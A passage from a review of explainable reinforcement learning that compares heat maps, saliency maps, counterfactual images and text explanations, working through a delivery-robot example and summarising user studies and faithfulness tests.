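| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid, random | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Grid, steady | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47* | weak | 0.24 |
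| Colours, eight levels | −0.40* | weak | 0.18 |

Every participant saw a heat map, so the drop in feature-ranking scores came from what the maps contained. However, the range of distortion was deliberately wide and included groups with almost no bearing on the reward, which would be expected to work less well than the good ones.

The link between complexity and workload is less certain, since it was significant for only one of the four reward functions. But it was significant in both tasks when the researchers pooled each task's two reward functions and allowed for differences between individuals. Each extra bit of complexity added about 34 points to the workload score in the grid task and 39 in the colour task. The estimated workload for a map with a single group was about 80 points in the grid task and 156 in the colour task. That gap is about as large as the effect of two extra bits,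 so the task and its display also seem to affect workload.

The display may also help explain why people's demonstrations in the colour task did not track distortion. In the grid task, the heat map covered the squares people had to cross, but in the colour task they had to look up each colour on a separate map and apply its value to the path. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step contributed to the weak result, as did some people finding the best path by guessing. The placement of information may therefore matter, but the two tasks differed in too many other ways to measure its effect.

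### Checking a learned reward

In the cases so far, the agent's reward was correct and a person only had to understand it. When an agent has to work out its reward from examples, a person also needs to check whether it got the right one. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) developed a method for this, REVEALE, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*. The agent starts with pairs of trajectories and a record of which trajectory in each pair is better.

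Several reward functions can usually fit such data. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who always stop for people walking dogs, but the data include no dogs on their own. The car might learn to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all. All four rules fit the data, but under some of them the car would not stop for a stray dog.

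REVEALE uses familiar situations to find the error. The checker picks a situation from the data, such as a person with a dog, and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent gives the reward and a feature attribution, a number for each feature showing its influence on the reward. A low number for "dog" can alert the checker that the agent may misjudge stray dogs, even if the checker never thought of that case. If the checker rejects the explanation, the agent offers another from a different reward function that fits the data, and the checker either ranks the two or supplies the correct attribution. The agent uses this feedback to revise its reward, and the process repeats until the explanations pass every test.

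The paper compares several kinds of attribution. One is the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as each feature increases. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so one fully correct attribution reveals the whole reward function. The paper's saliency method uses the same gradient but discards the plus and minus signs. With d features, that can leave up to 2^d reward functions, or eight for the delivery robot's three weights.

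Ranking explanations is easier than writing a correct one but gives less information. Mahmud and colleagues prove that each ranking of two random gradient explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven rankings would remove 99% of them. But real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for non-linear ones.

The table shows the average reward in three test environments with linear rewards. In training, the agent had seen no lava for the first environment, no dogs without people for the second, and water only in fixed places for the third. The explanation columns use feedback from rankings.

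| Test environment | No explanations | Saliency | Gradient | Best possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lava | −7.72 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Dogs | −4.19 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the water environment, the agent needed to learn only which feature mattered, and both methods worked perfectly. In the lava and dog environments, it also needed to learn whether the feature was good or bad, which the saliency explanations could not show. In the dog environment, the agent did much worse with saliency explanations than with none. Since the two methods differ only in the signs, this is good evidence that the missing signs caused the failure.

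Adding more ranked pairs of trajectories stopped improving accuracy after 128 pairs for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones, because further examples from the same source still left out the new situations. In the two environments with non-linear rewards, a route-planning task and a coin-collecting game, feedback on any of the explanations raised the average reward.

The paper describes the checker as a human, but the checker was almost certainly simulated, because the paper reports no participants and averages its results over 60 random seeds. The paper's proofs also assume that the feedback is always correct and that the checker and the agent judge similarity between explanations in the same way. A person might miss a low number for "dog" or lose patience before the sixty-fourth pair. The experiments show that the attributions contain enough information to correct a reward, which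 people would need, but not how often people would succeed.

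## Saliency maps and other marked images

A saliency map needs only an image and the agent's output, not the named features or reward types that weights and decomposed values depend on. Researchers can therefore make one for almost any agent that takes images as input, but the viewer has to work out what the agent does with the highlighted regions.

### Gradient, perturbation and attention maps

To make a gradient map, a researcher picks one output of the network, such as the Q-value of the chosen action. A computer then works backwards through the network to find, for each pixel, how quickly that output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and the map colours the pixel by the size of this rate. Gradients are quick to compute and exactly defined, but the maps are often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, say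 this is because changing thousands of pixels by tiny amounts tends to produce an image that the game would never show, whereas people think about changes such as moving the ball.

A perturbation map uses larger changes to the image. The researcher runs the agent on the original image, blurs or covers one patch, runs the agent again and records how much its output changed. Repeating this across the image gives every patch a score. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the result depends on what replaces the patch. A grey square hides a ball but also adds four new edges. Greydanus and colleagues instead used a soft blur, which makes an agent playing Pong less certain where the ball is. They blurred every fifth point in each direction, producing 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame.

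An attention map displays weights computed by the agent's own network. The network's designers build in a component that gives each region of the image a weight and multiplies the region's information by that weight before passing it on. Producing the map takes little extra calculation, but the designers have to plan for it before training. A high weight shows only that a region's information got through, not what the rest of the network did with it.

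### Scoring a change

Take an image I and a copy I′ that is blurred around one point. The policy score that Greydanus and colleagues give to that point is

S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here π_u is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network gives to the actions before turning them into probabilities. The formula squares the change in each logit, adds the squares and halves the total. A separate map uses the change in V, the agent's estimate of its future reward from the current state:

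S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The delivery robot has no logits, but its Q-values can stand in for them. Removing the mud raises the value of the short route from 13 to 16 and leaves the detour at 14, so the robot would switch routes. The policy score for the mud is ½ (3² + 0²) = 4.5. The value of the robot's best option rises from 14 to 16, which gives a value score of 2.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that the policy score counts changes to every action, including changes that have nothing to do with the action a viewer is asking about. Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

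P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

If â is the chosen action and s′ is the state after the change, the specificity of the change is how much of its share the chosen action loses:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

To measure relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and calculates the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far these shares have shifted, and is 0 if they are the same. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either of them is low:

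K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Removing the mud lowers the detour's share from 0.73 to 0.12, so Δp is 0.61. There is only one other action, so its share of the remainder is always 1, which makes D 0 and K 1. The mud's score is therefore (2 × 1 × 0.61) / (1 + 0.61), or about 0.76.

The table also includes a simpler score by Iyer and colleagues, the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. The parcel row assumes that the robot expects no delivery reward if the parcel is missing from its image.

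| What disappears | Short route | Detour | Greydanus policy score | Iyer score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mud | 13 → 16 | 14 → 14 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Parcel | 13 → −7 | 14 → −6 | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Mud, if the robot gained 3 for it | 19 → 16 | 14 → 14 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.20 |

The parcel greatly affects the robot's total reward but doesn't affect its choice of route. It would be about 90 times as bright as the mud on a map of the policy score, but dark on a SARFA map. The Iyer score misses the mud because the mud isn't on the route the robot took.

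SARFA's high score for the mud partly depends on there being only two routes. Puri and colleagues treat a pawn in one of their chess examples as irrelevant because removing it improves a different move without changing the value of the chosen one. Removing the mud likewise improves the short route without changing the value of the detour. If the robot also had a clean seven-step route, worth 13, K would fall to 0.67 and the mud's score to 0.55, although the robot's choice would still depend on the mud. The score also depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the original 0.76 to 0.14 without changing the robot's behaviour.

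### From a bright region to a prediction

People who use a saliency map to predict an agent's behaviour reason roughly that the agent uses the bright region, that it uses the region as they would, and that they therefore know what it will do. Each of these inferences can be wrong.

Some maps are poor evidence that the agent uses the bright regions. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five perturbation methods on agents for four games. They replaced the networks' learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change a lot when this happens. The maps that used the Greydanus policy score changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Scoring only the chosen action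 made the maps depend much more on what the layer had learned.

In another test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole image and gradually uncovered it, brightest pixels first. If a map is faithful, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. SARFA did best in three of the four games when they hid the image with black pixels. In Pac-Man, it scored 1.7, against 0.06 for a random map. But when they used random noise instead, SARFA scored −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. Making the SARFA maps with noise instead of black pixels reversed the pattern. No method did well on every version of the test, so a map's brightness partly reflects how its maker chose to hide parts of the image.

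Newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object over 50 frames and checked the totals against behaviour. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, agents trained with two algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while agents trained with two others had about 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks brought the first group close to complete failure during training and barely affected the second. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group.

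The four algorithms differ in more than saliency, so the Breakout result is only a correlation. A two-ball version of Pong gave a more controlled comparison, because the agents used the same algorithm and differed only in their rewards. When an agent could reach either ball but not both, it most often went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. These tests support using saliency to compare agents, but a single map of one frame gives a person much less evidence.

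*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) checked individual Super Mario Bros. frames by deleting highlighted regions. Removing an enemy or the top of a pipe changed the agent's action from an accelerating jump to the right to a plain jump, while removing the ground behind Mario did not change the action. These results are good evidence about those frames, but not about how the agent treats enemies in general.

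Even if the agent uses a region, the viewer may be wrong about how. Like the saliency maps that Mahmud and colleagues tested, the policy score has no sign, so the mud scores 4.5 whether the robot loses 3 or gains 3 for it. SARFA gives the two robots different scores, but only because the robot that gains from mud would take the short route anyway.

A region can also affect the agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, without affecting its next action. The displayed game score is a typical example, and Huber and colleagues report that every method they tested except SARFA regularly highlighted it. Greydanus and colleagues partly address this problem by showing policy saliency in blue and value saliency in red.

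When a saliency map highlights familiar objects, viewers can easily invent an explanation for it. Before a strong Pong agent's winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. They may be right, but playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would test this better than the map does.

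### Testing the stories

Researchers rarely run such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 relied on brightness as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental evidence, and for one of these the evidence was only more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were hard to test even in principle, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

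Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could rearrange the objects. Moving an object inside the game creates a normal image, whereas blurring a patch creates one the game would never produce. The researcher can also choose a change that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

The researchers started with a popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a gap in the bricks. The gap was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support this. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became dimmer in some positions and brighter in others. The pattern also changed when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The brightness therefore depended on where the gap was. This counts against the general claim, but the original map could still have been faithful. An agent that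 had learned to aim at gaps on only one side of the screen might produce the same results, and the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent aimed.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player in the saliency maps. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, and how much less depended on the change, so it does seem to have used the score. But the score stayed about as bright in the maps. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was significant. A viewer could have been right that the score mattered, but couldn't have told from the maps which changes would reduce the agent's reward most.

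The remaining explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to brighten on the saliency map as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation between distance and saliency (−0.28), while another showed a weaker one in the opposite direction. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, they found little sign of this pattern, with all five correlations between −0.07 and 0.04.

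Atrey and colleagues found that a convincing explanation based on saliency can fail when tested, so they recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and experiments to check them. They studied only two games and one training algorithm, which is too few to estimate how often such explanations are wrong.

### Two studies in which maps helped people

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from a task where the viewer only needs to know where the agent gets its information. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame, which encoded an expert agent's most probable move for some agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds of agent learned to imitate the expert and scored at least as well as a typical human player. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three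 games.

Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also recognised that the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Without them, the same percentage thought it relied on the ball.

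The result is useful for finding shortcuts of this kind, but everyone saw the plain videos first and no group watched them twice, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. The fault was also ideal for a saliency map, because hint pixels have no proper role in Breakout. Any brightness there was suspicious, and the students didn't need to know how the agent used the pixels. A robot that took mud into account but misjudged how bad it was would be much harder to catch, since its map would highlight the same cell as the map of a robot that judged mud correctly.

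Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could help people solve chess puzzles. They gave 40 players rated 1600 to 2000 a set of 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came with either no map or one of three maps marking the pieces behind the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, chose.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
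| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The three maps had the same format but highlighted different pieces, so the gap of nearly 48 percentage points between the best and the worst comes from their content. Players did worse with two of the maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but their results show them to be far worse. This inconsistency and the lack of reported significance tests are reasons to treat the exact figures with care.

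The study also did not measure how well players understood the agent. A map of the pieces behind the right move is a hint, and a player can use it without learning anything about Stockfish. In a further comparison, SARFA agreed more closely than the other methods with three expert players about which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles. This agreement may not show how the agent chose its moves, because an agent could choose a move for reasons that no expert would give, and a faithful map would then disagree with the experts.

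Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which removes one piece at a time, can't show the importance of an empty square. It also misses the effect of removing several pieces together. For example, if either of two mud cells were enough to rule out the short route, removing only one wouldn't change the robot's choice.

Some recent papers present new saliency methods without testing them on people. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), for example, presents a way to learn which parts of the input matter to several agents at once, but leaves user studies for future work.

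### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows a situation in which the agent would act differently, changed as little as possible from the real one. For the delivery robot, this could be the same floor plan without the mud, labelled "short route". Unlike a saliency map, the image shows the direction of the mud's effect, because removing the mud makes the robot switch to the route that had been muddy. For a robot that gained 3 from mud, the clean floor wouldn't be a valid counterfactual, because that robot takes the short route with or without mud.

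Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, classify saliency maps as explanations for developers and experts, and counterfactuals as explanations for non-experts. They also find that few methods produce counterfactuals for reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) adds that researchers have so far applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

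It is hard to edit a game frame so that it changes the agent's action and still looks like the game. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat this as a kind of image translation, similar to turning photographs of horses into zebras. They collect frames from the agent's play and sort them by the action it chose, so that all the "go left" frames form one group and all the "go up" frames another. A generator network then learns to turn a frame from one group into a frame that belongs in another. Its training has three parts:

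- A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated frames from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images.
- The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, and the generator tries to produce frames for which it predicts the requested action.
- Translating a frame to another action and back again should restore the original, which discourages needless changes.

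The generator learns from a prediction of what the agent would do, and the prediction can be wrong. When Huber and colleagues gave the generated frames to the agents, three Pac-Man agents chose the requested action in 46% to 59% of cases, and two Space Invaders agents did so in 53% and 70%. Roughly half of the Pac-Man images therefore misrepresented what the agent would do. With an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, the agents chose the requested action in only 17% to 28% of cases. The images also leave out movement. The agents receive four successive frames, but the method edits one frame and the test repeats it four times, so the images can't show that a ghost's direction mattered.

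The user study used the three Pac-Man agents, whose different rewards had led one to focus on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on avoiding ghosts. Participants saw five frames from each agent's play, with the action it chose. One group saw only these. The other two groups could also move a slider that turned each frame into a counterfactual, made with the old method for one group and the new method for the other, with the agent's new action written above it. All participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and scored a point for each agent they got right.

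| Measure | No counterfactuals | Olson method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants analysed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The new method did significantly better than both alternatives. The two counterfactual groups used the same slider and labels, so the difference between them came from the images, which differed in both visual quality and accuracy. The comparison with the group that saw no counterfactuals is harder to interpret, because Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual, which could remove inattentive participants only from the counterfactual groups.

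Although the groups differed in how well they understood the agents, they did not differ significantly in how well they chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. A person who knows that an agent avoids ghosts still has to judge whether avoiding ghosts wins points. Participants were no more satisfied with the new counterfactuals than with no explanation, and those who saw the old ones were significantly less satisfied. Some complained about visual flaws in the images.

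A counterfactual may be more useful when people can act on it directly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) considers users who can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. Its method works backwards to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a user study, seeing these states made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure. It also increased their satisfaction and trust and reduced their cognitive load. For the delivery robot, such an image might show a supervisor that cleaning one cell would be enough for the robot to deliver the parcel by the short route.

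## Text templates and generated sentences

A sentence can state what a viewer would have to infer from a saliency map, such as whether a robot avoids mud or seeks it. Many systems that explain agents in words fill in templates. To judge what a user can learn from such a sentence, we need to know which blanks the template has, where the words or numbers that fill them come from, and which question the sentence answers.

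The delivery robot's template for answering "Why this route?" is "The robot took the ___ because the ___ crosses ___ mud cell", with blanks for two routes and a number. The number could come from the agent's own estimate of the mud ahead, or from a program that counts mud cells on the floor plan without using any information from the agent. The sentence would read the same either way, but if the number came from the program, the sentence would also appear for a robot that had just learned to always turn left.

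The table shows four common kinds of template, filled in for the delivery robot.

| Question | What fills the blanks | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Expected number of events | "The detour is likely to take you through mud about 0 times, which is lower than any other action." |
| When do you do this? | Conditions that hold when the agent does it | "I take the detour when the short route has one mud cell and the detour is at most two steps longer." |
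| Why not the other action? | A chain of causes and effects | "The detour is more desirable because it keeps the wheels clean, and the goal is a clean delivery." |
| Why this action? | Estimated chance of finishing the task | "I took the detour because it has a 100% probability of reaching the door." |

### Expected outcomes and conditions

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, wrote templates for tasks with a complete model, which gives the rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Their sentences state how many times an action is likely to lead to a certain kind of situation. This number, λ, is tied to the agent's expected total reward, V:

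V = Σ_s λ(s) ρ(s)

Here ρ(s) is the reward in state s. For the detour, the counts are one delivery, six steps and no mud, which again give 14. The sentences include the counts but not the rewards.

One count can't justify an action, because a worse action may still lead to some good situation more often than any other. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of counts that would prove the action best even if everything left out of the explanation had the lowest possible reward. They call this a minimal sufficient explanation, a name that Juozapaitis and colleagues later used for a set of advantages. The older version can require more. In the later one, the gain on mud was enough to justify the detour. Here, an explanation that mentioned only the delivery would leave open the possibility that all six cells were muddy, which would make the detour worth 20 − 6 − 18 = −4. A second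 sentence, about clean floor, raises the guaranteed value to 14, above the short route's 13:

- "The detour is likely to take you to the door about 1 time, which is as high as any other action."
- "The detour is the only action that is likely to take you to clean floor about 6 times, which is higher than any other action."

Only readers who know the reward weights can tell from this that the detour is best. Others may wonder why crossing clean floor six times is good. But the method does keep explanations short. For a program that advised students on courses, it never needed more than two of four possible sentences. For a program that helped people with dementia wash their hands, it needed between two and six of 19.

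People may also want to know about the policy as a whole. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that let robots describe their policies and answer general and targeted questions. The algorithms work for controllers built from conditional rules and those that use reinforcement learning, including deep networks. To answer "When do you take the detour?", a system can collect the states in which the robot takes it, check which conditions from a list hold in each state, and find a short combination of conditions that holds in those states and no others.

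The answer can only be as precise as the designer's list of conditions. If the designer had included only "mud ahead" and "detour available", the closest answer would be "I take the detour when there is mud ahead and a detour is available", which is false when the detour is four steps longer.

### Causal chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* fills its templates from a graph of causes and effects. For an agent that plays StarCraft II, the graph links quantities such as the number of supply depots and barracks to the number of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Each arrow in the graph corresponds to an action. A person must draw the graph, and the program learns during training how much each action changes each quantity.

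When a user asks why the agent took an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. When a user asks why it did not take another action, the program works out the conditions that would favour that action and reports only how they differ from the current ones. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot instead of barracks. It has one depot, and the conditions for building barracks include having three. The finished sentence gives more supply depots as the reason and more destroyed units and buildings as the goal, but the template leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, which the program had.

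The answer to a "why" question depends on the graph and the current state, but not on how the agent chose its action. An agent that picked actions at random and happened to build a depot would get the same chain. The causal model should therefore be checked against behaviour, and the researchers did this by using it to predict the agent's next action. The simplest version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% in a walking task with continuous actions, which the method can't handle accurately.

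People's own explanations often refer to what an action makes possible later. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a future action to the chain, in the form "A enables B and B causes C". For the delivery robot, this could be "Turning left enables me to go round the mud, which causes a clean delivery." In a study with 90 people, these explanations did significantly better than two alternatives in collaborative situations, but it remained unclear how useful they are in other situations.

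### Probabilities and influences

A probability of success is easier to understand than a Q-value, but a system may calculate it from one. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) paired sentences that gave a robot's Q-value with sentences that gave its chance of reaching a table. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, describe three ways to obtain the probability. A system can keep a record of past runs, learn the probability alongside the policy, or estimate it from the Q-value with the formula

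P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R_T) + 1

R_T is the total reward for finishing the task, and the system limits the result to between 0 and 1. In one scenario, a Q-value of 0.621 and a total reward of 1 give an 89.7% probability of reaching the table, so the Q-value and the probability are the same quantity on two scales.

This template can't explain the delivery robot's choice, because both routes have a 100% chance of reaching the door. If we take the detour's 14 points as the total reward, the formula gives 100% for the detour but 98% for the short route. A user might conclude that the robot sometimes fails on the short route, when it only loses one more point there.

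*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* instead names the things in the environment that affect the choice. While the agent trains, separate models called influence predictors learn how strongly each source of reward affects each state. For a source c, the influence of action a in state s is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from that source on the next step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. When a user suggests a different action, the system simulates both courses, averages each influence over each course, and mentions the influences that differ. For the delivery robot, it might generate "If the robot goes straight ahead, it will pass through regions influenced by mud; turning left feels safer."

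This resembles reward decomposition, but the parts of a decomposed Q-value all assume that the agent follows its own policy, whereas the maximum in this formula assumes that the agent will do whatever leads to the most mud. Mud therefore has an influence even on a robot that is about to drive round it, and the influence grows as the mud gets closer. "Regions influenced by mud" describes this fairly well, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the robot expects to get muddy.

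Added together, the influences pointed to the agent's actual action 72% of the time in a simple grid world and 73% of the time in a more complex game. Agreement rose above 90% in the parts of the grid world with the strongest influences.

### Rationales and sentences by language models

Templates restrict the content of a sentence, but other systems learn what to write from people. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach by Ehsan and colleagues in which a model trained on human explanations takes the agent's state and action and generates what a person might say in the same situation. These sentences, called rationales, can give people useful ideas about what to do, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

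Suppose people steer the delivery robot by hand and explain their moves aloud. Many might go round the mud and say, "I didn't want to get stuck." A model trained on this speech could produce the same sentence for the robot, even if the robot can't get stuck and avoids mud only because it loses 3 points there. Someone who read that sentence would correctly expect the detour, but would be wrong to expect the robot to drive straight through the mud once it had better tyres.

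A general language model can also write about another agent's policy when given a log of states and actions, or figures such as Q-values. How far we can trust the result depends on whether the model only has to word an explanation or also has to find it. Chakraborty and colleagues had a language model put an explanation into a fixed template, so it could add little. A model that has to find the reason itself may give one that fits the log but comes from its training text about people and robots. For example, if an agent goes round the mud in ten runs, the cause could be a mud penalty or a habit of turning left, and a fluent paragraph about either could sound right.

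One way to check the paragraph is to give it to someone who has not seen the log, ask them what the agent will do on new floors, and compare their answers with what the agent does. If one of those floors had its detour on the right, the comparison would expose the agent's habit of turning left. It would not show that the stated reason produced the behaviour, because a different reason could lead to the same actions on every floor in the test.

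*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* cites preliminary work by Tambwekar and Gombolay suggesting that variations in the wording of explanations may not have a large effect.

### Is text the easiest format to use?

The argument for text is that people need no training to read it, and that a reason, a direction and a condition can fit in a few words. Participants in Taschdjian's study also preferred text to icons and charts. But a sentence that is easy to read isn't necessarily easy to use, and a short one has to leave things out. The delivery robot's explanation "I took the detour to avoid mud" is true, but a supervisor can't learn from it how long a detour the robot would accept.

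Designers can fix this problem by stating the quantity: "I will go up to two steps out of my way to avoid a mud cell." The supervisor can then predict what the robot will do on many other floors. The StarCraft II template could likewise have included the numbers of depots. But each added quantity makes the sentence longer, and a sentence with 12 of them would be harder to use than a table.

A contrastive question shows what an explanation can leave out. If the supervisor asks "Why not the short route?", the system can leave out the parcel, which is the same on both routes. A supervisor who still has doubts can ask a follow-up, such as "Would you go round if the detour had nine steps?" To answer, the system has to calculate or simulate what the agent would do on a floor it may never have encountered, which a template that only describes the last action can't do.

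There is little evidence yet on how much follow-up questions help. In the StarCraft II study, participants could ask several "why" and "why not" questions about each clip, and the number they asked was not related to how well they later predicted the agent's actions. But participants chose how many to ask, so the most confused may have asked more.

The vocabulary is a harder problem. Khan and colleagues assume that the variables in the model already have meaningful names, the causal method needs a hand-drawn graph, and the influence predictors need a name for each source of reward. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from its camera images to avoid anything dark, and "mud" is the only word available for such places. Every sentence about mud would look right until the robot refused to cross a black doormat. Asking more questions would not reveal the fault, because the answers would use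 the same word.

Wording can also suggest qualities the agent doesn't have. For example, "feels safer" in the influence template is a designer's wording for a lower number. The phrase is harmless if readers take it as a figure of speech, but a supervisor might expect a robot that "feels unsafe" near mud to be cautious on wet tiles too.

### Whether sentences help people predict

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, 120 people in four equal groups watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw only the clips. Another also received a graph and sentences based on one of Khan and colleagues' templates, similar to "action A is likely to increase variable P". The other two received causal sentences, one with the ordinary causal graph and the other with a more detailed version. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action,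 scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---:|
| None | 8.53 |
| Khan-style sentence and graph | 8.97 |
| Causal sentence and graph | 10.90 |
| Causal sentence and detailed graph | 10.20 |

A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The group with ordinary causal explanations did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.006) and the group with Khan-style sentences (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Khan-style sentences did not significantly improve on the clips alone (p = 0.93), though the study used only one simplified template rather than the full method with its minimal sets.

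Both the Khan-style group and the causal groups received a sentence with a graph, so the difference between them is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters. It doesn't show how well the sentences would have worked without the graphs. The causal explanations also got higher ratings than the Khan-style ones for completeness, detail and satisfaction, but not for understanding, and trust did not differ significantly.

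The first study in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* compared different explanation formats. Its 81 participants saw an agent on a grid with a goal and several coloured shapes, and one kind of shape was dangerous. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and the researchers then chose the dangerous shape so that this first prediction was always wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, and three of the groups also saw an explanation. Finally, all participants predicted the agent's move on two more grids with the same dangerous shape.

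| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---:|
| Experiential sentence | 85.7% (18 of 21) |
| Q-values | 66.7% (14 of 21) |
| Heat map | 63.2% (12 of 19) |
| None | 55.0% (11 of 20) |

Only the difference between the experiential sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences' lead over Q-values amounts to four people. Even a larger lead would be weak evidence about format, because the sentences named the dangerous shape, which was the main thing people needed to know for the next grid. The Q-values were averages for two routes on a grid that participants would not see again. The researchers acknowledge that they studied the content of explanations and that their baselines also differed in modality.

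A second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and replaced the pictures of its objects with unrelated ones so that participants could not rely on what they knew about such games. The 96 participants each predicted one of the agent's choices, saw an explanation of it, and then made a prediction about a new situation. The comparison explanation was also a sentence, giving the agent's value for each option, such as 6.99 for getting wood in one forest and 5.59 in another.

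| Explanation | First prediction correct | Later prediction correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experiential sentence | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Sentence with values | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| None | 37.5% | 34.4% |

In this study, the experiential group's improvement over the other groups was statistically significant. As in the StarCraft II study, one kind of sentence helped while another did no better than no explanation, which suggests that the usefulness of text depends on its content. Only the experiential sentence indicated what the agent would prioritise next.

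Participants also ranked the factors behind the first choice by importance. The experiential group made far smaller errors, but its explanation had already listed the most important factors, so the task partly tested memory. The prediction about a new situation is better evidence of understanding. Even so, one participant complained that the explanations covered what the agent was doing, "but not necessarily why".

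### Whether people like the sentences

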